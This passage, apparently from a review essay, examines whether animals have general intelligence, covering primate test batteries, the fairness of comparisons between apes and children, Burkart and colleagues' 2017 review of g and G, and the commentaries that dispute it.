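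Apes were clearly ahead of monkeys in earlier research, in Reader and colleagues' counts and in Deaner and colleagues' laboratory data. That lead mostly disappeared on this battery. Baboons and long-tailed macaques did about as well as apes in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012). In *The lemur baseline* (2020), three species of lemur scored above apes on theory of mind. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens also did about as well as apes.

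Apes may have little more general ability than monkeys or ravens. But it seems unlikely that lemurs understand other minds better than chimpanzees do. A simpler explanation is that the theory of mind tasks, one of which only requires following a person's gaze, measure something else in lemurs. The battery may also be too coarse to separate species, since guessing brings many of the scores closer together. The studies also used slightly different versions of the battery. The monkey researchers resized the apparatus and added control conditions, and the lemur researchers doubled the number of trials in many tasks. Without measurement invariance, equal scores aren't evidence of equal ability.

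### Was the comparison fair?

All the social tasks involved a human partner, which gave the children an advantage. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list five ways studies comparing apes with children had failed to match the groups: testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. They find all five mismatches in the 2007 study.

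Their main concern is that children grow up with people who point at things, hand them over and take them back, while most captive apes don't. In an older study of whether apes and children could use a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the children did better on average. When Leavens compared the children with only the two apes that people had raised in a human cultural environment, the apes did about as well. Two apes is a small sample, but their upbringing was more like the children's.

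Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. In earlier studies using the same social tasks, they saw no evidence that it mattered whether the partner was a human or a member of the animal's own species. The children were shyer than the apes, and the apes' boldness did not correlate with their social scores. Leavens and colleagues also object that the apes were in cages and the children were not, but in the 2007 test the children also sat behind a plexiglass window and made their choices through holes in it.

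None of these replies addresses the children's practice with human gestures. The chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks, so they can't have had a handicap that affected every task. But unfamiliarity with these gestures would lower only their social scores, and Herrmann and colleagues attribute that same pattern to evolution. The study can't separate the effect of an evolved social skill from that of the children's two years of daily practice.

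The evidence from dogs is inconclusive. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and suggest that this is because people have bred dogs to live in human cultures. Leavens and colleagues reply that one such study compared pet dogs, whose owners had answered advertisements, with chimpanzees from a zoo and a sanctuary.

Age is another problem, because the children were two and a half and the chimpanzees were ten on average. Wobber and colleagues (2014) compared young children with young chimpanzees and bonobos on 14 tasks, and added three controls for attention and motivation. They note that the abilities of humans and other apes seem much more alike in the first few months of life than later. The tie at two and a half therefore describes only one point in development, and anyone ranking species would have to specify the ages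 being compared.

Macphail's contextual variables, such as fear, hunger and eyesight, are a wider problem because any of them could raise a species' scores on many tasks at once. Macphail's 1982 argument is hard to refute because someone can always propose another such variable.

One way to check whether traits such as fear explain test scores is to measure those traits too. Burkart and colleagues describe a study in which Matzel and colleagues compared g in 43 mice with 21 measures of exploration, fear, senses and movement. Fear, sensory ability and general activity didn't explain g, but several kinds of exploration correlated with it. In later work, drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their test scores. These findings strengthen the case for g in mice, but they don't show that species differ in intelligence rather than in fear or motivation.

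Reversal learning partly avoids the problem in comparisons between species. Amici and colleagues (2010) discuss the transfer index, a version that corrects for the effort each animal needed to learn the original rule. The experimenter trains every animal to the same accuracy, then switches the rewarded choice and scores how well the animal copes. A monkey with poor eyesight or little appetite may need more training, but it starts the reversal at the same accuracy as the others. The correction fails if a handicap appears only after the switch, for instance if one species gives up sooner when the food stops coming.

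## Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik's 2017 review and the replies to it

Burkart and colleagues reviewed Matzel's mouse experiments and other evidence to find out whether animals have general intelligence, which they define broadly as reasoning ability and flexible behaviour. The alternative is that an animal's mind consists entirely of modules, specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one recurring problem. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence from rodents and primates fits a mixture of modules and general intelligence better than it fits modules alone.

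They attach a condition to this: other evidence has to show that general intelligence causes the general factor. By 2017 researchers had gathered much of that evidence for rodents but little for primates. In this table, "no" means that nobody had made the check:

| Had researchers checked whether the factor... | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| correlates with working memory, self-control and similar abilities? | Yes | Only for G |
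| rises when animals train those abilities? | Yes | No |
| correlates with brain size? | Yes | Only for G |
| predicts performance on very difficult tasks? | Yes | No |
| predicts whether animals can apply a solution in a new domain? | No | No |
| predicts success in life? | No | No |

The journal published 28 commentaries alongside the review. Several commentators accept that animals' test scores correlate but dispute the explanation.

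### Evidence from mice, dogs and birds

Much of the mouse work comes from Matzel's group. Its standard battery has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, avoiding something unpleasant, running a maze, telling odours apart, and finding the way through water. In the largest sample, 241 mice, the general factor explained 38% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23 between tasks. Five unrelated tests would give about 24% in a sample that size, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

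The small studies are weaker evidence. One, with 26 mice, reported that a general factor explained 27% to 32% of the variance in test scores, but in a sample that small, the first factor from five unrelated tests would explain about a third by chance. The case for g in mice therefore depends on the large sample, repeated results, and links between g and other abilities.

In a mouse version of the Stroop test, the animal has to follow one cue, such as a smell, and ignore a conflicting one, such as a sight. Burkart and colleagues report that g correlated most strongly with this kind of selective attention, less with how much a mouse could hold in memory, and only weakly with how long. Training working memory raised g, but by less when the training required less attention. Mice with higher g were also better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones.

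The one null result comes from Charles Locurto and colleagues, who tested 60 mice in 2003 and found that the first component explained only 19.4% of the variance. Their analysis included control tasks that measured activity and stress, which would dilute a cognitive factor. In a 2006 study, they found g only after removing the control tasks. Removing them is defensible, but it shows how much the result depends on which tasks are included.

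The results also depend on how researchers score the tasks. In an earlier study, Locurto and Scanlon gave two strains of mice five water-escape tasks. The first component explained 61% and 55% of the variance in the animals' times but only 28% and 37% of the variance in their errors. A fast swimmer would have good times on every task, whatever its intelligence.

Other evidence for g has similar problems. In the rat study that linked g to brain size, brain sizes differed because some rats were exposed before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth, which could impair many separate abilities at once. In a study of 30 rhesus macaques, the first component explained 48% of the variance, but the sample ranged from young adults to very old animals. If old monkeys do worse at everything, ageing alone will make the scores correlate.

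The evidence from dogs is thin. One study found correlations across three tasks in 13 dogs. Another, of 68 border collies, attributed 17% of the variation to g.

The three bird studies each used six tasks:

| Birds | Number | First component explains | Roughly expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowerbirds (Keagy and colleagues) | 21 | 27.5% | 31% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% | 33% |
| Bowerbirds (Isden and colleagues) | 11 | 44% | 37% |

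The last column estimates the percentage that six unrelated tests would produce in a sample of that size. Only the smallest study clearly exceeds it, and with 11 birds, its 44% could easily be luck. These percentages are almost no evidence for g in birds, though they don't count against it either. In a separate commentary, Irene Pepperberg argues that individual parrots and crows show general intelligence by solving a wide variety of problems. One of her parrots learned to use "none" when two objects had nothing in common or did not differ, and later applied it, without training, to a missing quantity. This is evidence that one bird was versatile, not that test scores correlate across many birds.

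### Evidence since the review

The 2020 meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* avoided the problem of inflated components by correlating tests directly, two at a time. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species and in five of the seven bird species. The positive manifold therefore seems to exist in animals, but it is weak, and the meta-analysis calls it relatively weak support for general intelligence.

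A reanalysis of an extended version of the data, covering 12 species, found that a general factor explained 30% of the variance. This may reflect the same weak pattern, because if seven tests all correlate at 0.185, their first component explains 30%. Woodley of Menie and colleagues also pooled rodent studies going back to the early twentieth century and found that a general factor explained 32% of the variance in mice and 55% in rats. Many early studies used mostly mazes, so the rat figure may partly reflect navigation skill.

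Noisy scores could make the correlations look weaker than they are. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies on 25 species, found that individuals perform with some consistency, both when repeating a task and across different tasks meant to measure the same ability. If the typical retest correlation were 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a correlation of 0.185 / 0.4 = 0.46 between the underlying abilities. That would be close to the average for human tests, although human scores are noisy too.

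### How g relates to G

Burkart and colleagues consider what each combination of results would mean:

| | No g found | g found |
|---|---|---|
| **No G found** | The species have only specialised abilities. | Only a few of the species have g, or the species are too close in G for it to show. |
| **G found** | Some species have accumulated more modules than others, or the studies were too small to detect g. | The species have general intelligence, provided other evidence supports both g and G. |

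Modules alone could produce G. Suppose one species has no special mechanisms, a second has one for remembering food sites, a third has that and one for using tools, and a fourth has both and one for keeping track of rivals. If each species scores 1 for every mechanism it has and 0 for every one it lacks, the three abilities correlate across species at between 0.33 and 0.58, although no species has any general ability.

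Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened in primates. Different species face different problems, so their modules should not fall into a neat order. Specialised skills also need little brain tissue, to judge by insects and fish, so an accumulation of modules wouldn't explain why G correlates with brain size.

Finding both g and G doesn't show that they are the same. Lewis and colleagues point out that species might differ because they face problems of different complexity, while individuals differ for some unrelated reason, such as how well their brains developed.

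In their response, Burkart and colleagues rely on a commentary by Woodley of Menie and colleagues to connect g and G. Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed Herrmann's tests of children and chimpanzees and found that the children's lead was larger on tasks with higher loadings. The correlation between lead and loading approached 1 as they discarded tasks on which the children's scores varied little, until only three tasks were left. If lead and loading were unrelated, three tasks would still give a correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time, and choosing which tasks to drop makes a high correlation more likely. The result is therefore weak evidence that g and G are one ability.

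### The cultural intelligence approach

Burkart and colleagues give two reasons why not all animals have a lot of general intelligence, even if it is useful. It needs a large brain, which uses a great deal of energy and slows development, and an animal working alone may never turn its ability into a useful skill. They argue that animals are more likely to develop such skills when they can watch others, so species with many chances to learn socially get more from each addition to the brain and are more likely to evolve general intelligence.

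Octopuses are an awkward case because, as Holekamp and Miikkulainen note, they have large brains for invertebrates, use tools and play, yet most live alone and die young. Burkart and colleagues reply that their approach identifies only what makes general intelligence easier to evolve when other conditions are equal. They add that nobody has shown whether octopuses have general intelligence or an impressive set of specialised skills.

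The approach also gives another reason g might not appear. An animal can use general ability to learn a skill and then practise it until it is automatic. Apes that grow up among tool users, for example, automatically see a stick as a possible tool. If some individuals practise tool use and others practise something else, their scores on different tasks may not correlate even though they all have general intelligence. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a missing factor no longer counts clearly against it. Lewis and colleagues complain that they can't see what evidence would disprove the cultural account.

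### Other explanations of a general factor

**Harmful mutations.** Arden and Zietsch expect to find g in most animal species, including any that lack general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, and a mutation that affects several abilities will tend to harm them all. Individuals with more of these mutations will do worse on many tests, so the scores will correlate. People with more stretches of DNA in which both copies are identical tend to score lower on tests, and such stretches allow hidden harmful mutations to take effect.

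This explanation covers differences between individuals but not between species. Arden and Zietsch suggest that G comes from differences in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres, either of which could affect many specialised abilities together.

Arslan and colleagues propose testing the mutation theory on genetically uniform animals, which should show a weaker general factor if the theory is right. One mouse study in the review comes close to this test. It used 56 mice of an inbred strain, which are nearly identical genetically, and reported a factor that explained 31% of the variance. But in a sample of that size, the first factor from five unrelated tests would explain about 29%, and the mice also differed in age, so the result is weak evidence for or against the theory.

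**Shared parts.** Franck Ramus, a cognitive scientist, revives an argument that Godfrey Thomson made in 1916. Each test draws on several mental functions, and each function contributes to several tests. Suppose there are three independent functions, A, B and C, which vary equally between individuals:

- Test 1 score = A + B
- Test 2 score = B + C
- Test 3 score = A + C

Any two of the three tests share one of their two functions, so they correlate at 0.5. A single general factor fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.71 for each test. Yet no function contributes to all three tests, so the factor does not correspond to anything in the mind.

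Ramus applies the same reasoning at other levels. One gene affects several features of the brain, and one feature, such as how fast nerves conduct signals, affects several abilities. When two species diverge, the genes that change will usually affect more than one ability, which produces G as well as g. Even modules that evolved for different purposes would be built from some of the same materials.

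Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that mental abilities start out independent and become correlated during development because they strengthen one another. For example, better memory might help a young animal learn about space, and learning about space might in turn exercise its memory. Individuals who start out strong in one ability then gain in others. This account allows for specialised abilities, provided they aren't completely isolated from one another. Burkart and colleagues consider it compatible with their own view, and suggest that species with larger brains, which take longer to mature, have more time for abilities to strengthen one another.

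Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which is a summary computed from measures such as a family's income and the parents' education and doesn't cause them. They likewise see g as a result of the correlations between task scores, not their cause. In their view, the correlations arise because many different tasks require attention and working memory, though each task also requires specialised processes.

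On this account, g could consist of different abilities in different species. Verbal skill is a large part of human g but can't be part of a mouse's. Kovacs and Conway think fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, is a better candidate than g for a real ability that evolved.

Many animal tests measure how quickly an individual learns which colour or place brings a reward. Van Horik and Lea argue that an animal that learns associations quickly would do well on all of these tests without reasoning. To separate learning speed from reasoning, they propose training every animal to the same standard and then presenting a single new problem that requires it to apply a rule. The link between g and reasoning by exclusion in mice suggests that g may involve more than fast association, but those samples were small.

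| Explanation | Could it produce a factor in a mind made of specialised parts? |
|---|---|
| Harmful mutations | Yes |
| Shared parts | Yes |
| Abilities that help one another | Yes, if the parts can affect one another |
| A summary of the scores | Only if the parts also share some general processes, such as attention |
| Speed of learning | Yes, if all the parts learn by association |

The training experiments help narrow this down because training can't remove a mutation. If training raises g, mutations can't be the whole explanation. But better attention would raise scores on many tasks whether attention is a part they share or the core of a general ability. The mouse work therefore indicates that attention is important to g, but it doesn't settle which of the accounts by Ramus, by Kovacs and Conway, and by Burkart and colleagues is right.

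In their response, Burkart and colleagues say that if g predicts other things about an animal, it no longer matters exactly how the correlations arise. Natural selection can act on how well several processes work together, even if no single process is "intelligence". This is a fair answer to the objection that g couldn't have evolved, but it helps less with comparing species, since two species could get the same score from different combinations of processes.

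They also suggest a test. If g mainly reflects health or the general condition of the brain, it should affect every ability, including those that depend on evolved modules. If it reflects general intelligence, the module-dependent abilities should correlate less.

### The dispute over ranking species

The psychologist Robert Sternberg accuses Burkart and colleagues of reviving the Great Chain of Being, another name for the ladder of nature that Reader and colleagues argued against. He thinks Burkart and colleagues' tests measure how closely an animal matches people's idea of intelligence.

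Sternberg's evidence comes from research on people. When the psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had any, they said they didn't know because they had never been there. Members of the Kpelle people in West Africa sorted objects by use rather than by category, and seemed unable to do otherwise until researchers asked them to sort as a stupid person would. They then sorted by category easily. If tests can be this misleading within one species, Sternberg's worry about comparing several is reasonable.

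Sternberg would instead judge animals by how well they adapt to the environments they face. Burkart and colleagues reply that growing thicker fur in autumn is also an adaptation, but nobody would call it intelligence. And if researchers tested food-storing birds only on finding stored food, they couldn't tell a specialised memory from a general one. Burkart and colleagues prefer to test animals on problems that are new to every species. But new problems can still suit some animals better than others. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the tests resemble problems that some species evolved to solve, those species will do better on most of them, and a G will appear even if the species don't differ in general ability.

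Arden and Zietsch accept that some species are more general in their abilities than others, and give raccoons and koalas as an example. They still advise caution about ranking, because "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat" and researchers know little about how abilities are organised within most species.

Howard Gardner, known for the theory that people have several separate intelligences, would replace the ranking with a profile for each species. The profile for bats would include echolocation and the one for songbirds musical ability, neither of which appears in a standard test battery. Profiles keep information that a single number loses. But Gardner concedes that even in people there are no comparable tests for most of the proposed intelligences, so nobody knows how strongly they correlate. If they correlated strongly, a single number would summarise the profiles well.

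Locurto raises a more practical problem. Human g predicts how people fare outside the tests, including how long they live. In animals, researchers have mostly shown that g predicts performance on further laboratory tasks, which is like adding more tests to the battery. The bowerbird studies are an exception, but their results conflict, since g correlated with mating success in the sample of 21 birds but not in the sample of 11.

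Burkart and colleagues agree that this evidence is missing. But they warn that g might not predict reproductive success even if it is real, because resources spent on the brain can't go to growth or breeding. Animals of middling intelligence might have the most offspring. That may be true, but then failing to find a link wouldn't count for much against g.

Not all of the commentators want to abandon G, and Lee and Chabris think genetics could show whether it is real. In people, g and mathematical ability have a genetic correlation of 0.74, so largely the same genetic differences affect both. Researchers could look for DNA changes of the kind that affect human cognition, count how many have occurred in each lineage, and check whether the counts match the species' ranks on G. The method isn't ready, as it would rely on genetic data about how long people stay in education, which also reflect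 personality. Lee and Chabris also want researchers to study language and spatial ability alongside g.

Burkart and colleagues do not propose a single ranking of animal minds. They expect closely related species with similar general intelligence to have quite different skills, because each species learns different things and has its own modules. They also reject using the variance explained by g to measure how much general intelligence a species has, so the figures of 48% for macaques and 38% for mice are no reason to rank macaques above mice.
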